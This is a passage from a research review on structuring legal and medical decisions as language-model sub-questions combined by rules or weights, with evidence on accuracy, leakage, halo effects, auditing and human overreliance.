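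| Structure | Example | Sub-questions | Combiner | Effect of one "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | Hearsay | One for each element | Written rule with "and" | Decides the case |
| Factors | Trade secrets | One for each factor | Weights or comparison with precedents | Usually removes one argument |
| Standard | Unfair contract terms | Typical signs, or the standard itself | Weights or a person's judgment | No fixed effect |

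Both ways of writing questions for a legal standard have drawbacks. One is to include a sub-question about "significant imbalance", but most of the decision then depends on one answer. The other is to fit weights to past verdicts, which avoids that problem but can fail badly. ICE-T, for example, missed 107 of 109 unfair clauses.

### A rule applied to the model's answers

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested the design for elements on hearsay and two other tasks. One was to decide whether a scientific abstract applies a given method to a given problem. The other was to decide whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Each of the three tasks had 94 test cases.

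The language model works in two steps. For hearsay, it first picks out the statement, the fact it asserts and the issue in dispute, and explains each choice. It then decides whether each of the five conditions in the hearsay rule is true or false, and justifies each answer from the text. A conventional reasoning program stores these answers and applies the rule.

The researchers ran 11 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the method with a direct question accompanied by four or five solved examples, and with a prompt to reason step by step before answering. They also tested a version in which the model answered the same sub-questions but made the final decision itself. The table shows the F1 score for "yes" cases, averaged over the models. The first row can be calculated from the number of "yes" cases in each test set.

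| Method | Hearsay | Use of a method | Trial eligibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 60.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Direct question with examples | 73.2% | 81.7% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.4% | 80.0% | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Sub-questions, model decides | 75.2% | 80.4% | 54.5% | 70.1% |
| Sub-questions, rule decides | 75.9% | 88.9% | 74.4% | 79.8% |

Sub-questions with a rule beat the direct question by 4.6 points on average, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). On hearsay alone, the gain was under three points and could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and step-by-step reasoning did slightly better. How the two methods compared on hearsay depended heavily on the model. The four OpenAI models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better with sub-questions and a rule than with step-by-step reasoning, while the other six did worse, including Qwen 3, which lost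 17 points.

The F1 score also exaggerates the average gain because it gives no credit for correct "no" answers. Accuracy, which counts them, rose only from 78.4% to 80.0%. The sub-questions led to more "yes" decisions, which caught 84.7% of the true cases instead of 69.0% but were right less often (79.4% against 85.3%). This may suit a lawyer who wants to flag all doubtful evidence for review, but a court that used these decisions to exclude evidence would wrongly exclude more of it.

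The fixed rule seems to be the most valuable component. When the model made the final decision itself, the average F1 fell by 9.7 points, to below the score for the direct question, so asking narrow questions did not help by itself. The rule's benefit varied widely, from 19.9 points for trial eligibility to 8.5 for the use of a method and less than one for hearsay. The large gain on eligibility is weak evidence for splitting a question into parts, because the only substantive condition in that rule is whether the statement follows from the criteria, which is the direct question again. Since the rule had nothing to combine, it probably helped by preventing the model from changing a good answer in the final step. This also makes the trace a more accurate record of the decision, which follows from the stored answers.

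Sadowski and Chudziak also tried paired questions, such as whether a statement was made out of court and whether it was made in court. In their earlier work, pairing had kept some models from confirming whatever the question suggested. With the newer models, it lowered the average F1 by 5.0 points, which is another reason to keep question sets short.

The researchers included one task where they expected the method to fail, identifying upper respiratory infections from symptoms. The method scored 0.145, compared with 0.979 for the direct question with examples. The same symptoms can fit several illnesses, so no list of symptoms is sufficient for a diagnosis. A legal team would risk the same kind of failure if its questions treated trade-secret factors or the signs of an unfair term as elements.

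Even the hearsay test covers only part of a lawyer's task. The descriptions are short and usually state the purpose of the evidence, and the rule includes only the definition of hearsay. A court would also have to consider the many exceptions under which hearsay is admissible.

### Recognising factors in a case

A model has to find factors before anyone can weigh them. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reports very high agreement between models and a human reader on all 26 CATO factors. One language model wrote thousands of passages of two to four sentences, each expressing a given factor. A second model labelled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. A person then checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels and agreed with the models on 217 (98.6%).

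This figure is weak evidence of performance on real judgments. The researchers kept only passages in which the models confirmed the intended factor, which removed many doubtful cases. A simple classifier using only words and word pairs also separated the passages almost perfectly. In a real opinion, several factors appear together, the parties dispute the facts, and the relevant details may be many pages apart.

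Zhang and Ashley mainly wanted to examine what happens inside the models, which a trace normally leaves unexplained. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each factor from the internal numbers that three small open models produced while reading each passage. It did so almost perfectly for every factor (AUROC of at least 0.998). Even a single internal feature, chosen from the thousands available, gave an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00.

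In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single predictor of two different factors, that the product could have been reverse-engineered and that the defendant actually reverse-engineered it. The difference matters in court because a defendant who used deception to obtain an easily discoverable secret has only the first factor in his favour. A team that uses these two sub-questions should therefore test whether its model confuses them. The internal features are not yet a reliable way to do this, because they may respond to familiar wording instead of the legal point, and the researchers did not test whether changing a feature changes the model's answers.

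Real cases are available for a harder test. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes 172 trade-secret cases whose factors legal experts had marked, and uses them to test search rules for one factor, security measures. Zhang and Ashley say their next step is to work with full judicial opinions.

*LAMUS* (2026) provides some evidence on an easier task, in which a language model labelled sentences from real US court opinions by their role, such as fact, legal issue, analysis or conclusion. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 87.3% of the sentences they checked (κ = 0.85), and the model agreed with them 89.2% of the time on average. A system could use such labels to pick out the sentences that state facts, but these figures don't measure the harder task of deciding which side a fact favours.

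### Legal concepts in car accidents

An insurer that divides blame for a car accident also weighs considerations for and against each driver. *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) studies how accuracy changes when a model may use only considerations that the law permits, which exclude, for example, a driver's nationality. Kenny and Shah worked with a global insurance company and used a dataset of 150,000 accident descriptions. Their model was BERT, the small language model that Urrutia and colleagues used, so it learned to recognise the considerations from labelled examples instead of answering questions in words.

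The model uses eight concepts, four for each driver: liable, not liable, took defensive action, and took no defensive action. It compares every sentence in the description with labelled examples of each concept and keeps the highest similarity score for each concept. It then weighs these eight scores to choose between "liable", "split liability" and "not liable" for the insured driver. An expert decided in advance whether each concept should count for or against each result. Training could change the size of a weight but not its direction, so evidence of fault could never count as evidence of innocence. CATO also assigns each factor to one side.

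The unrestricted model was right in 68.7% of cases and the restricted one in 60.8%. Guessing would be right in about 33%. The 7.34-point loss reported in the paper's abstract is an average of this result and a similar one on beer reviews.

Other results in the study suggest that the legal concepts caused only part of the loss. The restricted model read each sentence separately. A version that also did this, but learned its own concepts and weights, scored 63.3%, so about 5.4 of the 7.9 points were lost before the legal concepts were added. The version with legal concepts scored 66.3% when it could read sentences in context. An insurer using that version would get better decisions but a less accurate account of them, because it ranked the correct concept first for only 19.8% of labelled sentences, compared with 45.9% for the version that read them separately.

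The concepts were also hard to identify consistently. The two companies that labelled the examples agreed on a concept and roughly where it appeared only 61.2% of the time. One concept, "the insured driver is liable", also nearly repeats the verdict. Kenny and Shah chose such broad concepts over specific ones like running a red light because they would apply to more accidents. But telling a driver that the description matches the concept "liable" does little to explain why she is liable. The sentence the score was based on would be more useful to her, particularly if it mentions a red light.

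Eight of the company's claims adjusters then classified eight descriptions each. For half of the descriptions, they saw the model's prediction and the sentence that had influenced it most. They averaged 110 seconds per description with this help and 123 without it. Five adjusters were faster with it and three were slower, and the difference in the averages is well within the margin of error. Kenny and Shah report a statistically significant difference between the adjusters who sped up and those who slowed down, but they had grouped the adjusters on that basis, so some difference was guaranteed.

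The adjusters' average confidence was 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. They made only one mistake, on a description they had help with. Because there were so few mistakes and no group saw a black-box prediction, the study can't show whether the concepts help people catch the model's errors.

### When the dispute is about the question

Lawyers' deeper objection to all these systems is that a "yes" records a legal conclusion without the argument for it. For example, a company might protect its designs with passwords but let every employee copy them. Both sides could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the company took security measures. In the hearsay task, too, the hard part was often deciding the purpose of the statement. The rule added almost nothing because the model had already made the legal judgement in its answers.

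The usual reply is that the trace at least shows where the parties disagree. If they accept four of the five conditions for hearsay and contest the fifth, they know what to argue about, whereas with only a verdict, any of the five could be in dispute. I find this convincing for elements and for many factors, but the trace does not help much with standards. If a sub-question is whether there is a "significant imbalance", the trace only shows that the parties disagree about that, which they would already have known.

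A legal team can strengthen the reply by writing each disputed meaning into its own version of the question. In the password case, one version could ask whether the company took any measure to limit access, and another whether it also limited what employees could do with the designs. The combiner can then run once with each answer, as it could for the diabetes patient's unknown answer about wounds. If the decisions differ, the case depends on a question of law, which a person should decide.

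Models may also be able to flag contested questions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares the answers of language models and three human annotators to questions about court opinions and their dissents. The models were less certain on questions where the annotators disagreed with each other. Most disagreements between models and people also seem to come from models not committing to an answer, rather than taking the opposite view. An "uncertain" answer could therefore be a useful warning, although earlier results on heart-procedure records showed that models may rarely give one. All the models also agreed with people more often when they read the opinion and the dissent together. This is partly because the annotators had read them together too, but it still seems sensible to give a model both sides' arguments before it answers a contested question.

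Yu, Huang and Shao (2025), in *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, split six Taiwanese exam essays on family and inheritance law into 68 sub-questions, about 11 per essay. Most required a yes or no or a number. They tested four models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and marked an answer wrong if the model had confused the people or their legal relationships, even when the result was right. Accuracy was 82% to 84% with ordinary prompts and 86% to 94% with step-by-step prompts. If errors were independent, Gemini, the best model, would get every sub-question in an essay right about half the time, and ChatGPT about a fifth of the time.

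Each model also wrote the full essays, once directly and once after working through the sub-questions. A professor and a law student graded them blind and gave the essays written after the sub-questions about two points more out of ten on average. But a user had confirmed or corrected each intermediate answer before the model wrote the essay, so the gain is partly due to the user. The gain was over three points for the first essay, apparently on whether a marriage was valid, but only 0.12 for the third, apparently on limiting parental rights in the children's interests. With so few essays, this difference may be chance, but it fits the expectation that narrow questions help less with an open standard.

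Some errors remained even with this help. In an essay about bigamy, Gemini's direct answer treated an earlier divorce as a case of defective consent and cited a provision on fraud. In fact, the divorce did not meet the formal requirements. The step-by-step version found this defect and cited the right article, but omitted another relevant provision and did not clearly cite the rules on children born outside marriage. A fixed question set could have covered those rules, but someone first has to recognise that the case is about the form of the divorce. A set of questions about fraud would have produced an orderly record of answers on the wrong legal issue.

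### Predicting a ruling and justifying one

Predicting a ruling and justifying one require different question sets and different tests. A lawyer advising a client on whether to settle wants to know what the court will probably do, while a judge has to show that the law supports the decision. The lawyer might consider which country the applicant is suing, because some countries lose more often than others, but no judge could give that as a reason. Weights fitted to past rulings therefore suit prediction. For a justification, every sub-question has to concern something legally relevant, and the combiner has to follow the law.

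Much of the research on predicting rulings uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, often with the label "any violation", which means the Court found at least one breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. This label is a poor test of whether a system's reasons are correct. Suppose an applicant complains of an unfair trial and of censorship, and the Court upholds only the first complaint. A system that classifies the trial as fair and the censorship as unlawful is wrong about both, but its prediction of a violation is still scored as correct. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) distinguishes claims that succeed from claims that judges reject. A label for each claim would reveal both mistakes.

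Even when asked about one article at a time, a system can score well without any legal reasoning, because the Court finds a violation in most of the cases it decides. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent cases on freedom of expression. One of the three prompts they used set out the Court's method step by step. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 17 cases. GPT-5.4 also answered 17 correctly with two of the prompts, including the step-by-step one, and 18 with the third.

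Three law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's. They rated the model's reasoning more complete when the prompt set out the steps (4.45 out of 5, versus 3.95 without them), although accuracy did not improve. Across all ratings, completeness had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was right (r = 0.08). The students' scores varied too little for a firm conclusion, but measuring accuracy can't replace checking the reasoning.

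The Court's method in these cases combines elements with a standard. The Court asks whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. If there was an interference, a "no" to any of the other three questions means a violation. In a Turkish case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the interference was unlawful, but then went on to the next steps. Under a written rule, that answer would have led to a finding of violation. This would have been wrong, since the Court accepted that the interference was lawful, but a reader could have seen from the trace which answer to challenge.

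The model had more trouble with the last step, necessity. The Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. The model missed this practical point, and a yes-or-no question about necessity would not have supplied it. The students also found necessity the weakest part of the model's reasoning overall.

A ruling is a less certain label than it looks, because a Chamber of seven judges decides most cases and a Grand Chamber of 17 can reach a different result in the few it later reviews. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) trained models on cases about fair trials and tested them on rulings from both, using a correlation score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Models trained on Chamber rulings scored 14 on new Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings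 scored 0 on Chamber cases and 19 on Grand Chamber cases. The exact scores are unreliable because there were only 34 Grand Chamber test cases and results varied widely between runs. But they suggest that a model can learn patterns in one panel's rulings that don't help it predict the other's.

The label also doesn't show disagreement within a panel. A four-to-three ruling gets the same label as a unanimous one, and judges in the majority may have had different reasons, which is how the doctrinal paradox arises.

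### Facts written after the ruling

A further problem is that the input text usually comes from the "facts" section of the published judgment. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (2024) points out that the Court normally finalises this section only when it knows the outcome. The judges or their staff may therefore describe at length what turned out to matter and leave out what did not. For example, if the Court is going to hold that a national court never weighed free speech against other interests, the facts may well mention that omission. A sub-question about it would then get a clear answer, partly because whoever wrote the facts already knew the result.

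A question set does not remove this problem, because every answer comes from the same text. If the trace quotes the passage, a lawyer can see who wrote it and when, but not what the author left out. The facts section can also lack information that the Court had. In the Turkish case, the Court noted that the parties did not dispute the lawfulness of the interference. It may have learned this from submissions that GPT-5.4 never received.

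Sorting published judgments by outcome is different from forecasting decisions. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) separates three tasks: finding the verdict in a judgment, categorising a case from text written with the judgment, and forecasting a decision that the court has not yet made. Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers for *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) and concluded that only about 7% actually predict court decisions.

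To test a forecast, a legal team should use only documents from before the ruling, such as the application and the government's reply, and wait for the court to decide. To test a justification, it could have lawyers use the same documents to answer each sub-question independently, giving a reason and the passage they relied on. The team could then see whether the model's answers differ from the lawyers' on the facts, the meaning of a criterion or its weight.

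## Auditing a decision: what the answers reveal and what they can hide

Independent answers like the lawyers' are also the main tool for checking a contested decision. An auditor can use them with the trace to find which part of the decision was wrong. But a tidy trace can make a bad decision look sound.

### Auditing one decision

Suppose the combiner finds, based on a probability of 0.73, that the diabetes patient has a major complication, and she contests the finding. A doctor who took no part in the decision can audit it in five steps.

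The doctor starts with the quoted passages. A program has already confirmed that the words are in the record, so she reads the surrounding text to see whether they support the answer. The passage quoted for the "yes" on kidney damage might be a raised creatinine value from the day of admission. If the next page attributes the rise to dehydration and gives a normal value three days later, the answer is wrong even though the quotation is accurate.

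Next, a second doctor answers the five questions from the record without seeing the model's answers, which might otherwise influence her. This step can also catch missed findings, which the first step cannot.

A second language model would do this job more cheaply, but it might repeat the first model's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automated graders on 5,003 judgements about whether essays, chatbot replies and other texts met particular criteria. One grader was Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, three language models from other companies gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from those companies repeated the errors too. Some of the human labels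 used to identify these errors may be questionable, and none of the texts were patient records. But the result suggests that agreement between two models is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The first doctor then recalculates the score from the stored answers and weights. If she gets 0.65 instead of 0.73, for example, the program that made the decision may have handled the "unknown" answer differently than the written procedure specifies.

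In the fourth step, she changes one answer at a time to find out which ones could reverse the decision.

| Sub-question | Stored answer | Changed to | New probability | Decision reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any major complication | yes | no | 0.45 | yes |
| Retinopathy | no | yes | 0.88 | no |
| Wounds or amputation | unknown | no | 0.65 | no |
| Kidney damage | yes | no | 0.40 | yes |
| Neuropathy | no | yes | 0.87 | no |

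Only two answers can reverse the decision on their own, so an auditor with little time could check those first. The table also shows that the doctor's choice of answer matters when the evidence is poor. If she finds the record unclear about kidney damage and changes the answer to "unknown", the probability falls only to 0.57 and the decision stands.

Finally, the doctor checks whether the questions leave out a relevant fact. It helps to list the relevant facts before reading the questions, because seeing the questions first might limit what she thinks of. Suppose the patient's kidney damage comes from an inherited disease, but the questions don't cover the cause. Every answer could be correct even though the patient has no complication of diabetes. Similarly, a contract clause that lets a platform raise its prices may look less unfair if another clause lets the customer leave without charge.

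### Auditing the whole system

Audits of contested decisions miss people who never complain, such as patients who do not know they were passed over for a trial. A hospital therefore also needs to audit a random sample of decisions by comparing the model's answers with human answers. It should calculate each question's error rate separately for each patient group. A legal team could do the same for applicants with and without a lawyer.

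Small differences in accuracy between groups can compound when a decision depends on several answers. Suppose the model finds 90% of true "yes" answers for one group and 75% for another, perhaps because the second group's records are spread over several hospitals. If a trial requires three such answers and the errors are independent, 73% of eligible patients in the first group pass, but only 42% in the second. To measure a rate of about 90% to within ten points, an auditor needs around 35 true "yes" cases for each question in each group, so a random sample will often contain too few people from a small group.

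One way a protected trait such as sex, religion or ethnic origin can affect decisions is by leading the model to answer the same question differently for people with the same relevant facts. To test for this, the hospital can change only the trait in a copy of the record, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications, and count the answers that change.

A correct answer can also stand in for the trait. To test for this, the hospital can try to predict the trait from the answers alone. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, show how accurate such predictions can be, using photographs of celebrities labelled with gender and 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. Five models predicted the labelled gender from the other attributes with F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.99.

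A successful prediction doesn't prove that the decisions are unfair. Whether a patient needs an interpreter is closely related to ethnic origin but also relevant to a trial that requires English. In a model that predicts readmission, the same question needs a better justification. The hospital can refit the combiner without the question and compare the decisions for each group. It should then repeat the test, because a related question, such as one about missed appointments, may take over some of the weight.

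### Leakage

Feng and colleagues illustrate leakage with a question about whether a bird has a gray breast. For a bird with a blue breast, a person would answer no, or 0. A model that gives soft answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, might return 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. The combiner can use the 0.2 as a clue to the species. A reviewer would correctly take it to mean that the breast is probably not gray, but would have no reason to suspect that it also carried information about the head.

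Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this by comparing the model's answers with the true ones. For question *i*, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(model's answer, label) − I(true answer, label)] / H(label))

H is the uncertainty about the label before anyone knows the answer, and I (mutual information) is how much knowing the answer reduces that uncertainty. The score is positive if the model's answers are more informative about the label than the true answers are.

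Plain yes-or-no answers can leak too. Suppose 100 of 200 patients were readmitted, and 50 of these and 40 of the others smoke. Smoking is barely related to readmission in this group. But the model wrongly answers "yes" for 20 readmitted non-smokers, perhaps because their notes describe them as very ill, and "no" for 10 smokers who were not readmitted. It is right for 85% of patients, but it answers "yes" for 70 of the readmitted patients and only 30 of the others. The true answers remove 0.7% of the uncertainty about readmission and the model's answers remove 11.9%, so the leakage score is 0.11. The combiner would give the smoking question a large weight, and a doctor might conclude that smoking has a large effect on readmission.

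ICE-T's combiner learns from the language model's own answers and can exploit mistakes like these. Parisini and colleagues regard models with yes-or-no answers as free of leakage by definition, but their models of this kind learn both steps from human labels for the concepts.

Their experiments also show that perfect accuracy can hide leakage. They trained two models on computer-generated images of simple objects, and both predicted the concepts and the final label perfectly. They then replaced the soft values predicted for the concepts with the true yes-or-no values. One model's accuracy did not change, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points because its combiner relied on extra information in the soft values. A hospital can run a similar test by giving its combiner human answers for a sample of records. Parisini and colleagues note that a large drop in accuracy proves leakage, but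 that a model can pass this test and still leak. Their score correlated with such drops on all eight datasets (*r* = 0.49 to 0.84).

In their test, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts from least to most relevant, measured by how strongly the true values correlate with the label. They then train one simple classifier on the true values of the first concept and another on the model's values, and repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. If the model's values predict the label better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. The score averages these advantages and runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for models that learned the concepts from different sources.

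| Source of the concept labels | Celebrity faces | Simple 3D objects | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Yes-or-no answers from LLaVa | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP (LaBo) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

LLaVa answers questions about images, CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a description. Leakage scores vary so much between datasets that a hospital can't rely on another project's result. A model can also have a low leakage score and still predict poorly. With labels from LLaVa or Grounding DINO, the models for 3D objects leaked little, but their predictions were close to random.

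These experiments used images and models that had learned to predict the concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, tested mainly on synthetic data. Leakage may be lower in a question-set system, because nobody trains the language model on the final label. But a program that searches for predictive questions may favour those whose answers leak. A hospital could test for this by adding a few irrelevant questions, such as whether the patient has a pet. If the model's answers to these predict the label better than human answers do, its other answers may leak as well.

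### The halo effect

Leakage can occur through a halo effect, in which the model infers the diagnosis or verdict from one part of the document and answers the other questions to fit. After reading that a patient has had "poorly controlled diabetes for thirty years", it might treat a remark about tired legs as evidence of nerve damage. The answers then support each other, which makes the trace more convincing.

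Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo effects in 12 language models that each gave 977 Brazilian school essays five separate scores. After a statistical model accounted for each essay's quality, each grader's severity and each category's difficulty, what remained of one score should have been unrelated to what remained of the others. Instead, the average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the language models.

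These models had given all five scores in one reply. When six of the cheaper ones scored each category in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This result supports asking each sub-question separately, but it comes from an exploratory test on essays, reported in a preprint. However, Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models both with a single call and with separate calls, and found shared errors in both cases.

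Human graders also show halo effects. On two sets of English essays, none of the language models had a stronger halo effect than the worse of two trained human graders. However, the measured effect depends on the method. For the same human graders, it was 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another, so it makes little sense to compare figures from different studies.

A single irrelevant sentence can influence a model. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model judged business models after reading who supported them. Naming Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel shifted its judgements by 12 to 13 percentage points. A famous specialist's name in a patient's record might have a similar effect.

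A hospital can test for halo effects by asking the model the questions all together, separately, and separately with the suggestive passage removed. Suppose that 100 records mention "multiple diabetic complications" but contain no specific evidence of neuropathy. The model wrongly answers "yes" on neuropathy for 24 records when it answers all the questions together, 15 when it answers them separately, and 6 when it answers them separately with the phrase removed. Answering together then accounts for 9 of the 24 errors, and the phrase accounts for another 9.

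The removed passage must not be legitimate evidence for the question, or a reasonable inference will look like a halo effect. In a published judgment, the text to remove is the section that announces the outcome and any earlier sentence that reveals it.

### The direct question among the features

Leakage lets a hidden verdict influence the decision through answers to other questions. In ICE-T, Muric and colleagues give the combiner the verdict openly, as one of five features: the model's answer to the direct question. They treat this feature like the other four, but the combiner may give it far more weight.

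Suppose the weights are 4.0 for the direct question and 0.3 for each of the others, with a constant of −2.0. If the direct answer is yes, the total is at least 2.0, so the decision is yes. If the direct answer is no, the total is at most −0.8, so the decision is no. The other four answers can change the decision only when the direct answer is unknown. The trace still lists all five answers and their contributions, but for most documents the decision is just the model's black-box answer to the direct question.

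*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in models with what it calls a bypass, a connection that gives the final step information about the input in addition to the concepts. Leakage scores for the concepts can miss this problem. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), four kinds of concept model had concepts-task leakage scores between 0.002 and 0.108. The model with the lowest score predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts did not explain its decision.

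To test for this, an auditor can keep the direct answer fixed and try all 81 combinations of the other four. If none of them changes the decision, the direct answer determines it. The auditor can also refit the combiner without the direct question and see how much accuracy falls. A large fall would mean that the narrow questions cannot support the decision on their own. A small fall would be a good reason to drop the direct question, provided that none of the others repeats it in different words, as the coronary disease questions do. Muric and colleagues have published the language models' answers, so anyone who also has the labels can refit the combiner for ICE-T without new model calls.

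If accuracy matters more than the explanation, keeping the direct question is reasonable, but the trace should show its weight prominently. Another option is to ask the direct question separately and use its answer only to send a case to a person when it disagrees with the combiner's result.

### Missing criteria

If a question set omits an important criterion, the combiner gives that criterion's weight to the questions correlated with it. Suppose a committee accepts 10% of patients who have never had a heart attack and don't take two heart medicines. A past heart attack raises the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points, and taking two medicines raises it by 10. Of the patients on two medicines, 70% have had a heart attack, compared with 20% of the others. If no question covers heart attacks, the combiner's estimate of the effect of taking two medicines will be 30 points instead of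 10.

If no question covers heart attacks, the combiner learns only that the committee accepts 48% of patients on two medicines and 18% of the rest. The medicines therefore seem to add 30 points:

10 + 40 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 30

A patient on two medicines who has never had a heart attack gets a predicted chance of 48%, although her real chance is 20%. A patient who has had a heart attack but takes fewer medicines gets a predicted chance of 18%, although the real chance is 50%. A reader checking both traces would find the arithmetic correct and conclude that the committee cares mainly about prescriptions.

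Missing criteria can also increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using only concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere in the body. During training, the model may learn to encode information about the spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

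The researchers tested this by removing many of the concepts from five datasets. Accuracy fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%, even with the true values of the remaining concepts. Models trained on the incomplete concept sets leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. A language model not trained on the label has less opportunity to adapt its answers this way, so missing concepts are more likely to cause a misleading weight or a wrong decision than leakage.

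To look for missing criteria, an auditor can collect pairs of documents that have the same answers but different correct labels. A specialist then reads each pair and writes down the difference that matters. If the same difference keeps appearing, it probably needs its own question.

Parisini and colleagues also recommend trying increasingly complex combiners on the true answers. If none is accurate enough, the set of concepts is probably incomplete. If no more concepts can be added, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for this approach. Their conclusion seems right for decisions based on written criteria, but less clearly so for predictions such as readmission.

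### Does splitting make the reasoning more faithful?

The four problems above limit what a trace can explain, but splitting a question does seem to make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. The main evidence comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. The paper compares ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question. In one, the model wrote and answered sub-questions within a single text. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context and then used the answers to reach a conclusion.

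The researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed, and also tried to bias the model with misleading prompts. Answering each question in a separate context gave the most faithful reasoning but kept only part of the accuracy gain from ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The study used general question-answering tasks and models that are several generations old, so the size of the improvement may differ today.

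In these experiments, the model still drew the final conclusion itself. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also from 2023, Lyu and colleagues had a model translate each problem into symbolic steps and used a conventional program for the last stage. Sadowski and Chudziak followed the same principle in recent tests on hearsay and other tasks, leaving only the model's answers unexplained.

### Do people catch more errors when they see the parts?

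Experiments with people give reason to doubt that a visible structure makes mistakes easier to find, although developers often assume it does. *Ask, Don't Judge*, for example, says that narrow questions make an evaluation easier to inspect and diagnose.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used two or eight features. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

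This result is a serious problem for the claim that a trace helps reviewers, because a linear pricing model closely resembles a fitted combiner. But the participants were not experts, and they had no source document to check. A doctor with a quotation and a record can check one against the other as well as inspect the weights. The result is still a good reason to keep question sets short and to show reviewers the passages before the arithmetic.

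Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

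| AI support | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The same might not be true of a trace, because a "yes" on kidney damage with a quotation is much more specific than a highlighted region. But the study shows that clinicians can follow a bad model even when an explanation offers clues that something is wrong.

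Trials with language models have found similar problems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The trial did not compare formats, so it can't show whether separate answers would have helped.

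*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared search results with a language model's explanations as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking factual claims. Reading an explanation was faster than reading search results and about as accurate overall, but people relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving explanations both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance. Showing search results and an explanation together was no better than showing search results alone. This suggests that the source passages in a trace may matter more than the model's reasons for each answer.

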